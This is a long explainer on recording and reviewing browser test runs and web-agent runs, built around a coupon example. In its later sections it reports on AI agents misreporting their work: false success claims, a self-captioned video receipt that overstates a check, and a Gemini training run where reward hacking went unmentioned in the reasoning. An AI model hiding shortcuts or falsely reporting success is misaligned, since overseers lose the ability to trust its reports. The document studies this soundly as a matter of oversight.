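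In *Understanding Flaky Tests*, Eck, Castelluccio and Palomba (2019) asked 21 professional developers to classify 200 flaky tests they had fixed, and then surveyed 121 developers. The main challenges developers reported were reproducing the failure and identifying its cause.

A trace should help with both, since it lets the engineer study a failure without reproducing it. How much time this saves is unclear, because there appears to be no controlled study of Playwright Trace Viewer or Cypress' Test Replay. The claimed savings rest on accounts from the tools' makers and users. For example, *Debugging with Cypress vs. Playwright* (Shalwani, 2024), a post on Cypress' blog, claims that Cypress' time travel "significantly reduces the time and effort needed to pinpoint issues". The post contains no measurements, and its purpose is to argue that Cypress is better than Playwright.

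Wang and LaToza's experiment is the closest thing to a controlled test. They compared Chrome DevTools with Replay, a commercial debugger that records a web program as it runs and lets the developer step backwards through its code. The researchers put four bugs into Excalidraw, an online whiteboard. The participants, mostly master's students and junior engineers, each had up to 40 minutes for one bug with DevTools and up to 40 minutes for another with Replay.

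| Result | Chrome DevTools | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Median number of times a participant reran the program | 10 | 2 |

Recording led to a statistically significant drop in how often people repeated the bug, but made no significant difference to their success or the time they took. One reason they weren't measurably faster was that Replay could jump from a mouse click to the code that handled it, but not from something wrong on the page to the code that had drawn it. Participants also had trouble rewinding the recording to a particular line.

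These results apply only partly to test traces. Only five people tried each bug with each tool, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and all of them were new to Replay. More importantly, the participants could reproduce the bugs whenever they liked, whereas a CI failure may never happen again on the engineer's machine. The experiment didn't cover such failures, which are where a stored run should help most.

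Earlier studies of recording tools had mixed results. One tested Timelapse, a research tool that records a web page's inputs so that it can rerun the page exactly. Twelve web developers did one task with Safari's usual tools and another with those tools plus Timelapse. Timelapse didn't significantly improve their speed or success, or reduce the share of time they spent reproducing the problem. It made reproducing the problem so easy that they seemed more willing to do it repeatedly. According to Wang and LaToza's review, the tool's features also distracted less-skilled developers.

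The same review describes two tools that did make developers faster and more successful. Whyline lets a developer ask why a program produced a certain output, and Hypothesizer suggests possible causes and helps test them. Both do part of the work of tracing a symptom to its cause, which Timelapse left to the developer. Test trace viewers also leave most of that work to the engineer, although they narrow the search to one action and its requests.

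People may like a recording tool whether or not it saves them time. *Benefits, challenges, and usability evaluation of DeloreanJS* reports a trial in which 30 students used a debugger that can go back to earlier points in a program's run. They gave it an average usability score of 71.6, compared with 55.8 for Firefox's debugger. The scores make users' praise for such tools more credible, but they don't measure how quickly the students found bugs.

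There is decent evidence that recordings reduce reruns, but little evidence that they shorten debugging overall. The case for keeping traces of CI failures is still strong, because without a trace the engineer may be unable to examine the failure.

### Causes outside the trace

The coupon trace shows that the server took 5.6 seconds to respond, but it doesn't show why. The server may have been restarting, or its database may have been busy with something else. To find out, the engineer has to find the request in the server's logs, using its time or an identifier from its headers.

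A test can also fail because of another test that doesn't appear in its trace. Cypress' guide to CI failures warns that tests in CI may run in parallel or in a different order than on the engineer's machine, so one test's leftover data can affect another. If a price-editing test leaves the coffee at $60.00, the coupon test's trace will show the wrong price but not the test that changed it.

It helps to check what else failed in the same run. Parry and colleagues grouped 810 flaky tests by how often they failed together and found that 75% belonged to a cluster, and that clusters averaged 13.5 tests. If a shop's coupon test times out in the same minute as a dozen of its other tests, the cause is probably something they share, such as the server, and a single repair may fix them all.

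People also often suspect a heavily loaded test machine, but the trace panels don't show processor load. In *On the Impact of Hitting System Resource Limits on Test Flakiness*, Leinen, Perathoner and Pretschner (2024) measured processor load during 232 interface tests for macOS programs, 23 of which were flaky. The flaky tests spent more time at the processor's limit than the stable ones. But their failing runs spent less time at the limit than their passing runs, which the researchers hadn't expected. A busy machine is therefore a poor default explanation for a failure unless someone has measured the load.

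The recorder can also miss state inside the browser, such as the cookies that Test Replay leaves out. No trace described here includes the values of variables in the page's script. Suppose the server had returned $40.00 after 0.3 seconds, the console had stayed empty and the page had still shown $50.00. The trace would point to the page's script but wouldn't show which line was wrong. The engineer would have to reproduce the failure with a debugger open to find that line.

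## Running recorded browser steps again

The Recorder panel in Chrome DevTools can replay recorded steps on the live page, which is less tedious than reproducing a failure by hand several times.

### What the Recorder stores

To make a recording, the engineer presses a button and goes through the coupon flow once by hand. Chromium's *Recorder*, the notes that come with the panel's source code, explains that DevTools puts a script into the page, which detects each user action and reports it back. DevTools turns these reports into a list of steps. It also adds two steps at the start, one to set the window size and one to open the page. The click on Apply might be stored like this:

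```
{
  "type": "click",
  "target": "main",
  "selectors": [["aria/Apply"], ["#apply-coupon"], ["text/Apply"]],
  "offsetX": 31,
  "offsetY": 14
}
```

The offsets give the click's position within the button, in pixels. A typing step holds the field's final value, here SAVE20. No step records the total on the page or the server's response.

The selectors are alternative ways of finding the button. During a replay, the Recorder tries them in order and uses the first one that works. According to Emelianova's *Features reference*, it starts by default with the element's accessible name. It then tries CSS selectors, which use attributes such as test labels and ids, then paths through the page's tree of elements, and finally the visible text. If the shop renames the button "Use code", the first selector in the example fails, but `#apply-coupon` still finds the button.

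The Recorder doesn't capture hovering, because most hover events are irrelevant and would clutter the recording. If the coupon field were in a menu that opens on hover, the replay would time out until the engineer added a hover step by hand.

Engineers can also add waits. A `waitForElement` step pauses the replay until the page has a certain number of matching elements, or an element with a particular attribute or text. A `waitForExpression` step pauses it until a JavaScript expression returns true. The Recorder's assertions are also `waitForElement` steps, so the coupon flow could end with one that waits for the total to read $40.00. Without it, the replay would be of little use as a test, because the panel's source code (Chromium, 2023) counts a replay as successful if every step finishes without an error, even if the page still shows $50.00.

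The Recorder can export a finished recording in several formats. JSON is best for a bug report because a colleague can import the file and run the same steps. Before the first import, Chrome warns that an untrusted recording could let an attacker take control of the computer, and the user has to type "allow importing" to continue. The Recorder can also export a script for Puppeteer, a browser-automation library, with or without an audit by Google's Lighthouse tool. An engineer can add loops to a Puppeteer script but can't import it back into the Recorder. Extensions add formats for Cypress, WebdriverIO and other testing tools.

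Google's pages are inconsistent about whether the Recorder is still a preview feature. The tutorial calls it a preview, and Chrome for Developers' *chrome.devtools.recorder* applies that label to the programming interface for Recorder extensions, but the Chrome for Developers overview of the panel doesn't use the label. Google still maintains the panel. Releasebot's *Google Chrome Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements, lists small accessibility improvements to it in Chrome 157 and 158, released in November 2026. Nearly five years after the launch, the label is probably out of date.

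### Does the coupon still fail?

A trace of the failed coupon test shows what happened overnight, and running the steps again shows whether the problem still exists. If the total is $40.00 this time, the server may have recovered, or someone may have fixed the problem. If the total is still $50.00, the engineer can inspect the fault on a live page.

The Recorder can pause at a breakpoint before any step and then continue one step at a time. While it is paused, the engineer can use the page and open the other DevTools panels, according to Chrome for Developers. In the coupon example, the engineer could pause just before the click on Apply, set a second breakpoint in the page's script, and watch the script handle the server's response. A stored trace doesn't allow this because it doesn't contain the running program.

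The engineer can also change the replay conditions. The Recorder's default time limit for a step is 5.0 seconds, so a server response that takes 5.6 seconds would make the final check fail here too. Raising the limit to ten seconds shows whether the total is late or never changes. Another setting imitates a slow mobile connection. If the total still reaches $40.00 on that connection, but later, the page's script can handle a late response. This is a rough test because the setting slows all of the page's traffic, not just the coupon request. The Recorder also has three slower replay speeds for when the steps go by too fast to follow.

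One successful rerun is weak evidence against an occasional failure. If the coupon fails in 5% of runs and the runs are independent, 20 reruns have a 36% chance of all passing. The engineer would need 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The panel's "Measure performance" button also runs the steps again. Chrome records a performance trace, a detailed timeline of the browser's work, during the new run and then opens it in the Performance panel. If the original run was slow because the server was overloaded, the new timeline may look normal.

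A replay can erase some of the little evidence the Recorder keeps. According to the source code, the panel stores one screenshot for each section of a recording, or roughly one per page visited. Replaying the steps replaces these screenshots with new ones. An engineer who replays the steps to find out why the basket showed $50.00 could therefore lose the original screenshot of it.

### What can go wrong on a live site

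The most obvious problem is that the page may have changed since the recording. Emelianova warns that code changes can break selectors, especially on sites with automatically generated CSS class names. If none of a step's selectors work, the replay stops with an error. It's worse if a selector finds the wrong element. If the shop adds a gift-card form with its own Apply button above the coupon form, the replay might click that button, and the total would stay at $50.00 for a reason unrelated to the original failure.

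A site can also vary between runs even if nobody edits the page. In *MCFLY*, a paper on a debugger for web pages, Vilk, Berger and colleagues (2018) avoided live sites in their measurements because updates and A/B tests could change the program between runs. An A/B test shows different versions of a site to different visitors.

Logins cause similar problems. The Recorder stores the user's actions but not the session that kept the user logged in. If that session has expired, the first step may open a login page instead of the coffee set's page, and the next step will fail. If a different customer is logged in, the steps may all work but use that customer's basket and discounts.

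The recording session may have changed the shop's data. As with a retried test, a single-use coupon may already have been used. The basket may also still contain the coffee set from the recording. In that case the replay adds a second set, and SAVE20 brings the total to $80.00. The check for $40.00 then fails, even though the discount is correct.

The most serious risk is repeating something that can't easily be undone. The checkout in Emelianova's tutorial ends with a click on Submit, which is harmless on a demo page but could place a second order in a real shop. "Measure performance" also replays the steps, so it would place an order too. Single requests in the Network panel carry the same risk. Chrome for Developers' *What's new in DevTools (Chrome 152)* (2026) announced that the panel's "Replay XHR" command is now called "Resend" and works on many more requests. The new name is better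 because it makes clear that the server will receive the request again.

The safest approach is to run the steps on a test copy of the shop, with a fresh customer account and a payment card that can't be charged. If the problem occurs only in the live shop, the engineer can delete the Submit step or put a breakpoint before it, although adding a coffee set to the basket may still reserve stock.

### Running the page without the site

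A time-travel debugger avoids these hazards by recording what the browser receives. It can then rerun the page's code without contacting the site, and the developer can step through that code backwards as well as forwards. Vilk and colleagues built McFly as an extension to Microsoft Edge and describe it as the first such debugger for web applications.

Earlier tools such as Timelapse could repeat a recorded session, but they couldn't save and restore the page's state partway through. To go back one line of code, they had to start again from the beginning. McFly saves a checkpoint every two seconds, containing the script's data and the state of the page, including form values, cookies, timers and unfinished requests. It stores this state compactly, for example by saving an animation's current frame number rather than the thousands of pixels on the screen. Between checkpoints, it logs server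 responses, clock readings and the order of events.

Suppose the page's script writes the wrong total 7.3 seconds into a session, and the developer wants to see the line that ran just before. McFly loads the checkpoint from 6.0 seconds, runs the code forward using the log, and stops at that line. The script receives the server's original response from the log, so the shop never gets a second coupon request.

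Vilk and colleagues measured the costs on small programs that they ran for about ten seconds each:

| Cost | Average |
|---|---|
| Slowdown while recording | 4% |
| First step backwards | 3.8 seconds |
| Later steps backwards within the same event | 0.36 seconds |
| Size of a compressed checkpoint | 0.5 MB |

At that size, a minute of browsing would need about 15 MB of checkpoints. This overhead seems acceptable for debugging, though it could be higher for large commercial sites. Maintenance was the harder problem, because McFly needed changes inside Edge to read and restore details that browsers normally hide, such as the progress of animations. It didn't support 3D graphics through WebGL or sound through Web Audio, and adding either would have required further changes to the browser.

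Microsoft used core parts of McFly in a debugger for Node-ChakraCore, a version of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Node.js programs have no web page to restore, so the debugger didn't need the most difficult part of the research.

Replay, the commercial debugger in Wang and LaToza's experiment, took a similar idea further in the browser. In the longform.social interview *Jason Laster*, its co-founder says Replay began as an internal project at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. By 2021, its users included developers at Stripe and on Facebook's React team, according to *Investing in Replay*, an announcement from a16z, one of its investors.

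Replay works closer to the operating system than McFly did. Replay's *Travel back in time* explains that a page's scripts can change their data billions of times, so saving every change would make the browser far too slow. Replay's browser instead saves the inputs it receives, such as network data and mouse clicks, and the effects of timing between its threads (the parts of a program that run at the same time). Later, the same browser runs again on those inputs. Unlike the usual trace viewers, Replay lets an engineer select a step in a recorded Cypress test and jump to the code in the page that handled it, as its *Cypress timeline* describes.

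Replay still offers the debugger, but it now mainly promotes Replay QA, in which AI agents explore an application, write tests, record the sessions and look for the causes of failures. Developers can also connect their own coding agents to a recording. One bug in Replay's public gallery resembles the coupon example. A checkout button reads "Pay $117.00", but the shop charges the price before the discount if the customer applies the discount code after the checkout page has loaded. DOM snapshots of that page would look correct, so a reviewer would have to examine the payment request or the script's data to find the error.

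### Turning an agent's run into a script

Repeating recorded steps has also become a way to make agents cheaper. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the LOOP Skill Engine, which lets a language model do a repetitive task once and then repeats its actions without using the model again.

During the first run, the engine records each tool call the model makes, with its inputs and result. It rejects a recording that is empty, has an error word in a result, has no step that writes a file, or uses a file-editing tool that depends on the file's exact contents. The engine then substitutes placeholders for the text that should change between runs. In a weather report, for example, the date becomes "current date" and the forecast becomes "the result of step 2". It replaces longer pieces of text first, so that replacing "Beijing" doesn't break up "Beijing, sunny, 25C". On later runs,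 it fills in the placeholders and carries out the steps in order.

In the main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the time, ran a script to get the weather in Beijing, and added the result to a log file. This took an average of 7.82 seconds with the model and 0.90 seconds without it. In 100 replays of one recording, the replay engine used the same tools in the same order every time.

The paper also reports large savings in tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, based on a simple calculation. An ordinary run uses 500 tokens, so a task that runs every half hour uses 720,000 a month. The engine uses 1,050 tokens to record the task and none after that, a saving of more than 99.8%. For a daily task, the saving is 93%.

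The 99% success rate in the paper's title has much weaker support, because none of the experiments measures how often the task produces a correct result. Wang and colleagues argue that if the first run is right, later runs will be too, because the model was the only source of randomness. But their proof covers only the number and order of the steps. The engine doesn't check whether the results still make sense, so if the weather script started returning yesterday's forecast, the engine would log it every time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a poor first run becomes permanent.

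A script made this way from the shopping agent's run would have the same problem. The agent tried SAVE10 before switching to SAVE20, so the script would enter both codes every time, although the first is unnecessary. If the shop later withdrew SAVE20, an agent could read the refusal and go back to SAVE10. The script has no such branch, so it would enter SAVE20 and continue with whatever total the page showed.

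Rerunning a recorded script is fine for a routine job that rarely changes, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose the coupon SAVE20. The script contains the result of that choice and runs without calling the model. Even a hundred reruns wouldn't show how often the model would choose SAVE20 if it saw the same page again.

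## Recording an agent's run

To find out why an agent chose one coupon over another, a reviewer needs the model's input and output at that step. A browser trace contains neither, because the recorder captures what happens in the browser and the model runs outside it.

### Fourteen steps without an error

Suppose a customer tells an agent to "order the coffee set at the lowest price the shop offers". The agent takes 14 steps:

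| Step | Where the agent is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A blank page | Opens the shop |
| 2 | Front page | Clicks "Offers" |
| 3 | Offers page | Clicks "Coffee sets" |
| 4 | List of coffee sets | Clicks the $50.00 set |
| 5 | Product page | Clicks "Add to basket" |
| 6 | Product page | Clicks "Basket" |
| 7 | Basket, total $50.00 | Types SAVE10 |
| 8 | Basket | Clicks "Apply" |
| 9 | Basket, total $45.00 | Clicks "Checkout" |
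| 10 | Checkout form | Looks up the customer's address in an address book |
| 11 | Checkout form | Fills in the name, street and postcode |
| 12 | Checkout form | Fills in the card details |
| 13 | Order summary, $45.00 | Clicks "Pay", after the customer approves |
| 14 | Confirmation page | Reports success |

In its last message, the agent said it had ordered the set at the lowest price, $45.00, with the coupon SAVE10. But the Offers page at step 3 had a banner that read "Coffee sets: 20% off with SAVE20". The banner was an image, and the code appeared nowhere else in the shop. With SAVE20, the customer would have paid $40.00.

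An engineer who opened this run's browser trace would find nothing to investigate, because every action succeeded, the Errors tab is empty and the timeline has no red line. In the failed coupon test, the engineer worked backwards from the failed check, but this run has no check to start from.

The coupon test had an assertion because a developer had worked out beforehand that the total should be $40.00. The customer also set a standard by asking for "the lowest price", but nobody can work out what that price is without knowing every coupon the shop accepts.

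The agent's run also has no test source code. An engineer who reads the line that types SAVE20 knows what the action is for, since a colleague wrote it for that purpose. The trace of the agent's run shows a click on "Coffee sets" at step 3, but not whether the agent had finished looking for coupons by then or hadn't thought about them yet.

### What to store besides the browser trace

The record of an agent's run therefore needs several things that a test trace can do without:

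| Addition | In the coffee run | What a reviewer might wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| The request and any standing instructions | "Order the coffee set at the lowest price the shop offers" | The run succeeded, because the customer got a coffee set |
| The exact observation at each step | A text outline of the Offers page | The model read the banner and ignored it |
| The model's full output | Its stated reasoning, its chosen action and its last message | The agent never considered coupons before step 7 |
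| The model's version and settings | The exact model name, and how much reasoning the harness allowed | A new model behaves like the old one |
| Tool calls outside the browser | The address lookup at step 10 | The agent made up the address |
| Human approvals | The customer's yes before step 13 | The agent spent the money without asking |

The log has to record the model's exact name, because "Claude 4.6" could mean either Sonnet or Opus, and the two can perform very differently. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), several models attempted the same 207 tasks in a business program called ERPNext, using the same Playwright browser tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 61.8% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 81.6%.

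The versions of the browser tools also affect what an agent can read. From version 1.65, Playwright's accessibility snapshots omit text that the browser doesn't render, including text directly inside a closed `<details>` section, which a visitor has to click to expand. If the shop had put SAVE20 in such a section, an agent using version 1.64 could have read it right away, while the same model on the same page with version 1.65 would have had to open the section first.

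Bechard and colleagues also show how much can happen outside the browser. In one example, agents had to order an iPad Pro from a company catalogue. One agent, which worked only through a terminal, wrote the order to a temporary file and, after trying several wrong addresses, sent it straight to the server. Another, which had a fixed set of tools, found the iPad but had no tool for ordering it, so it opened a support ticket instead. A browser trace of either run would be empty. Such runs may become more common because they are cheaper. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, terminal agents completed 72.7% of the 729 tasks at an average cost of $0.56, compared with 72.2% at $3.29 for agents that used a browser.

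For approvals, the record should include the question as well as the answer. If the harness displayed "Pay $45.00 for the coffee set?", the customer approved a payment but had no way of knowing that a better coupon existed. The record should also show who performed each action, because people can step in without being asked. Playwright's dashboard, for example, lets a person click into an agent's browser session and take over.

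### Step 3, written out

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, a paper on a system that helps people check web agents' answers, give a compact notation for such a record. A run is a sequence of steps, and step number $i$ has four parts:

$$s_i = (o_i, r_i, a_i, u_i)$$

Here $o_i$, $r_i$ and $a_i$ are the observation, the stated reasoning and the action, and $u_i$ is the address of the page where the action took place. The observation may include the result of the previous action, and the action includes its parameters, such as the element to click.

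Zhang and colleagues needed a common format because harnesses keep very different logs. Browser-use, one of the harnesses they used, stores a tree of nested operations with start and end times, while another stores a flat list of messages. Both harnesses repeat the same cycle of observation, reasoning and action, so their logs fit the four fields.

For step 3 of the coffee run, the record could look like this:

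```
step   3
o      - heading "Offers" [ref=e4]
       - img "Coffee offers" [ref=e6]
       - text: 10% off your order with SAVE10
       - link "Coffee sets" [ref=e9]
r      "SAVE10 takes 10% off any order. I'll find the
       coffee set and use the code in the basket."
a      browser_click { target: "e9" }
u      /offers
page   DOM snapshot and screenshot, in the browser
       trace under call@3
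```

The last entry links the step to the browser trace, where the reviewer can see the Offers page with its banner. This entry isn't one of HANSEL's four fields.

The action can't be understood without the observation, because `e9` is only a label in that one snapshot. According to Playwright's *Snapshots*, such a label stays valid only until the page changes, so `e9` could be the Pay button ten steps later. Playwright 1.65 can turn a label into a locator written as code, here something like `get_by_role("link", name="Coffee sets")`, which a person can understand without the snapshot. The harness has to do this before the click, while the label is still valid.

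The address is useful for grouping steps. Steps 7 to 9 all take place in the basket, for example, so a viewer can fold them together. But the address can't replace a record of the page, because anyone who opens the basket's address later will see their own basket, probably an empty one.

### The page and the observation

In the record of step 3, the code SAVE20 is on the page but not in the observation. The code appears only within the banner image, and the outline's line for the banner contains only the image's text description, "Coffee offers", which the shop's developers wrote for people who use screen readers.

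A reviewer who had only the screenshot would see SAVE20 in large letters and might decide the model was careless. With only the observation, the reviewer would find a single coupon in the whole run and might decide the agent had done its job. With both, the reviewer can see that the code was on the page but never reached the model, which suggests the fault was in the harness. A more careful model would still have missed the code, but giving the model a screenshot at step 3 might have helped.

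The harness in this example is reasonably designed. Playwright's browser tools for agents return accessibility snapshots by default, which makes sense because text takes less processing than images and a label identifies an element exactly. Playwright's guide suggests adding screenshots for charts, canvas apps and pages with many images, but the agent, or whoever set it up, has to know in advance which pages need them.

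The observation can shrink in other ways. These options come from the same guide and from Playwright's *Configuration*, the reference for the settings of these tools:

| Option | What the model receives | Possible effect in the coffee run |
|---|---|---|
| `depth` | Only the upper levels of the outline | SAVE10 disappears too, if it sits deep in the page |
| `target` | One element and its contents | The model sees the coupon form but not the total |
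| `browser_find` | Lines that match a search, with a few around them | A search for "SAVE" finds SAVE10 and skips the banner |
| `filename` | No outline in the response, because it goes into a file | The model has to open the file to read it |
| `--snapshot-mode=none` | No automatic outlines | The model clicks Apply and doesn't see the new total unless it asks |
| `--image-responses=omit` | No images | The model can ask for a screenshot and not get the picture |

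The search is the most misleading of these. An agent that searched the Offers page for "SAVE" would look thorough in the list of actions, and its result would be correct for the text the search covered.

Timing can also make a screenshot differ from what the model saw. By default, Playwright's agent tools wait up to 500 milliseconds after an action for the work it triggered to finish. If the shop's server took two seconds to apply a coupon, the observation after the click on Apply could still show $50.00, and the model might conclude that SAVE10 didn't work. A screenshot from a few seconds later would show $45.00 and make that conclusion look unreasonable.

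The harness should save the observation as the exact text and images it passed to the model. Reconstructing it later from the stored page means guessing which options were on, how long the harness waited and which version of Playwright made the outline.

### Switching the trace on

With the accessibility snapshots and screenshots that Playwright 1.63 can save for every action, a trace can hold something close to both sides. Two options turn them on:

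```python
context.tracing.start(
    snapshots=True,
    aria_snapshots=True,
    screen_snapshots=True,
)
```

The viewer's Display Aria mode puts the screenshot next to the outline. (Aria is a web standard for describing page elements to screen readers.) When the reviewer points at a line in the outline, the viewer highlights that element on the screenshot. At step 3, pointing at `img "Coffee offers"` would highlight the banner containing SAVE20, so this is probably the quickest way to spot the cause of the $5.00 mistake.

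Playwright still makes the outline specifically for the trace. If the harness gave the model only a search result, the viewer will show a full outline that the model never received. The new mode is good for finding text that an outline misses, but reviewers have to check the harness's own log to see what the model read.

An agent can also turn on tracing itself. Playwright offers its browser tools through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools. Starting the server with `--caps=devtools` gives the model several more tools, including `browser_start_tracing` and `browser_stop_tracing`. Playwright writes this trace to disk during the run, so if the harness crashed at step 9, the trace should still contain the earlier steps.

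The start tool takes no parameters, and its documentation mentions only screenshots and DOM snapshots. To record accessibility snapshots as well, a harness will probably have to start the trace in its own code. That is better anyway, because with the tools, recording depends on the model, which may start the trace late, stop it early or never start it.

Coding agents that work from a terminal have matching commands, `playwright-cli tracing-start` and `playwright-cli tracing-stop`. Both the server and the command-line tool also accept `--save-session`, which records every session without any action by the model. According to Playwright's documentation, this option saves traces for the command-line tool but a session log for the server, so a team that relies on it should check which files it gets. The server also deletes old files when its output folder exceeds the limit set by `--output-max-size`,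 so a team that sets a low limit could lose its older traces.

Even in a complete browser trace, the rows don't match the agent's steps one to one. Step 10 of the coffee run, the address lookup, has no row because nothing happened in the browser. Step 11 can have three rows, since one tool call can fill in the name, the street and the postcode. A harness that runs Playwright itself can group the rows by step with Playwright's `tracing.group`, which puts a series of calls under a heading in the viewer. The harness would open a group called "Step 11" before carrying out the model's request and close it afterwards. A reviewer can then use the step number in the harness's log to find the rows that the model's output caused.

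### The reasons an agent gives

An engineer can see what a test action was for from its source line, but the $r$ field can't be read the same way. Playwright clicks Apply because it is executing the source line. The model produces the reasoning as text, just as it produces the action, and that text may leave out something that influenced the choice.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports an unusually direct measurement of such omissions. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end.

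*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the training, words connected with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

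This was a small training run that didn't feed into any released model, and the penalty encouraged the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, an incentive a shopping agent may not have. The figures therefore don't measure how often an ordinary agent's reasoning is incomplete. Even at the beginning of training, though, 11.2% of shortcuts, or about one in nine, went unmentioned. The result is also a warning to any team that both reviews its agents' reasoning and trains on it. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

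Reasoning can also be false. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a summary that says an agent found a product meeting every condition, when the agent never applied the right filters and missed a product that qualified. A reviewer can catch this by comparing $r$ with the observations and actions around it. If the agent in the shop wrote "I checked all the available coupons", the record would show that it opened only one page of offers and tried only one code.

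At step 3, the stated reasoning fits the observation well, since the outline had one code and the model planned to use it. But the record can't establish whether the model would have chosen SAVE20 if it had been able to read the banner. It may well have done so, but it might also have stopped at the first coupon it found and written much the same sentence. To find out, someone has to run the step again with the banner's text included.

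The reasoning is still worth storing because it suggests what to test. The harness should label it as the full text or a summary, since some model providers return only a summary, which may leave out further information.

### Video receipts

An agent can also record its own work. Playwright 1.59 introduced "agentic video receipts", in which a coding agent finishes a task and then films a walkthrough for a person to review. The agent starts and stops the recording and can add title cards and labels that name each action.

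In a sample from Playwright's release notes, an agent has added coupon support to a shop. It records a video of itself typing the code SAVE20 and clicking the button, then checks that the discount label contains "20%". The video ends with a card titled "Done" that reads "Coupon applied, discount reflected in total", but the agent never checks the total. If the label changed to "20%" and the total stayed at $50.00, the check would pass and the card would still appear. An attentive viewer might notice the wrong total if it was in the frame, but the card makes viewers less likely to look.

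Making a receipt for the coffee order after the task would be awkward, because the agent would have to buy a second coffee set to film the checkout again. It could instead film the original run with the recording tools in Playwright's *Video Recording*. If it started the camera at step 7 and added the title "Applying the best coupon", the film would accurately show SAVE10 being entered, the total falling to $45.00 and the payment succeeding, but it would leave out the only page that mattered.

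Some of what these films show is also decoration. The title cards fill the screen and blur the page behind them. The moving cursor is an animation, and since version 1.64 it has moved between clicks along a smooth, natural-looking path. It makes the film easier to follow, but it doesn't show how the agent moved the mouse.

Playwright promotes receipts, which are captioned videos of an agent's work, as faster to review than text logs. It gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible for a short demonstration, and a video is a good way to show a colleague that a new coupon form works. A receipt is a poor basis for deciding whether an agent did what the customer wanted, because the agent chose what to record and wrote the captions.

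A harness can lose data or contain bugs, so its record may be incomplete, but the gaps don't depend on what the model includes in its output. To keep it that way, the harness should start recording before the first step, stop after the last one and store the files where the agent can't write. Otherwise, an agent with a terminal on the same machine might overwrite its own trace, perhaps accidentally while tidying up a folder.

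### Card numbers and other secrets

A record this complete contains data that nobody should keep. At step 12 the agent types the customer's card number, which can end up in the action's parameters, the DOM snapshot's form values, the payment request and the screenshot. If the model typed the number itself, it's in the model's output too. The trace may also hold the customer's address and login cookie.

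Test traces have the same problem on a smaller scale. Playwright's documentation warns that they can contain a test user's password, access tokens and source code, and advises teams to upload them only to trusted storage or to encrypt them first. The coupon test can use a made-up customer with a card that can't be charged, but an agent shopping for someone uses that person's real account.

The best protection is to keep the secret away from the model. Playwright's agent tools can read secrets from a separate file. The model then types a placeholder such as `CARD_NUMBER`, and Playwright enters the real number into the page. If the number later appears as plain text in a tool's response, Playwright removes it before the model sees it. The harness can therefore store exactly what the model saw without storing the card number.

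Playwright describes the feature as "a convenience, not a security boundary". It looks for matching text, so it might miss a number that the page displays with spaces between the digits. It also filters what the tools return to the model, but the browser trace records the page itself, including the real number. *Playwright MCP and CLI now redact secrets from console logs*, a post by the testing company Bug0, says that console logs escaped the filter until a recent fix and advises teams to assume that any trace contains secrets.

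The trace therefore needs redaction of its own, before the file is copied anywhere. Currents, a company that sells test reporting, points out that a secret in a saved trace remains after the program ends, unlike one in the program's memory. Deleting the secret from the file a week later doesn't remove it from copies already in a backup or on a colleague's laptop.

Cypress now redacts Test Replay's network data on the user's machine before uploading it. According to Cypress' *Test Replay now redacts sensitive network data before upload*, this is on by default and replaces login details and similar values with "(redacted)". Request times and status codes remain, so an engineer could still diagnose the slow coupon server from the recording. LangWatch's *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces* describes a service that redacts traces when they arrive, before storing them. It replaces each credential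 it recognises with a marker and keeps the surrounding text. Redacting on the user's machine is safer because the secret never leaves it, but a central service can apply the same rules to every agent in a company.

LangWatch's examples also show how secrets get into an agent's trace without anyone typing them into a form. A user may paste a key into the request, or the agent may open a settings file that contains a password. A rule that covers only web forms and network headers would miss both.

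Redaction can also remove evidence. A filter that looks for strings resembling passwords might delete a coupon code, and then the reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent entered SAVE10 or SAVE20. Giving each hidden value its own label, such as `[CARD-1]`, lets the reviewer see whether two steps used the same card. Screenshots need separate treatment, because a text filter can't find a number in an image. The simplest solution is to take no screenshots while the card form is open and to note in the record that the gap is deliberate.

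After redaction, the team must still decide who may open the trace. In Cypress, everyone with access to a project can see its replays, including the network log. That is reasonable for a test with an invented customer, but too broad for real people's purchases. Files that a CI run saves for download can be even more exposed. GitHub automatically checks such files for secrets and reports any it finds as a security error. It also recommends storing only information that is meant to be public, a standard that an agent's trace rarely meets.

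Most reviewers of the coffee run don't need to see the checkout. They could work from the request, the observations, the model's outputs and the pages from steps 1 to 9. One or two named people could keep access to the full trace for disputes about the payment, and the shop or the agent's operator should set a date for deleting that trace.

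## Judging whether the agent's result is right

A reviewer has to decide whether the result of the coffee run was wrong before looking for a faulty step. The order went through, the customer will receive a coffee set, and the agent reported in its last message that it had found the lowest price.

### How much the agent's report is worth

Agents often report success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the stored data their actions should have changed. Some of the runs simulated customer service tasks, such as changing a flight or arranging a refund. The agent claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs. In a telecom test, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3%. Advani warns that more tests of this kind are needed to show that the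 independent check explains the lower rate.

Browser agents make similar mistakes. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that had to return an item to Amazon. The researchers had it receive a forged response with status 200. The agent took this as proof that the return had gone through and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Four of the six agents that read pages as text ended nearly every run by declaring it complete, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. The researchers made these tasks difficult on purpose, so the rates are probably lower for ordinary shopping.

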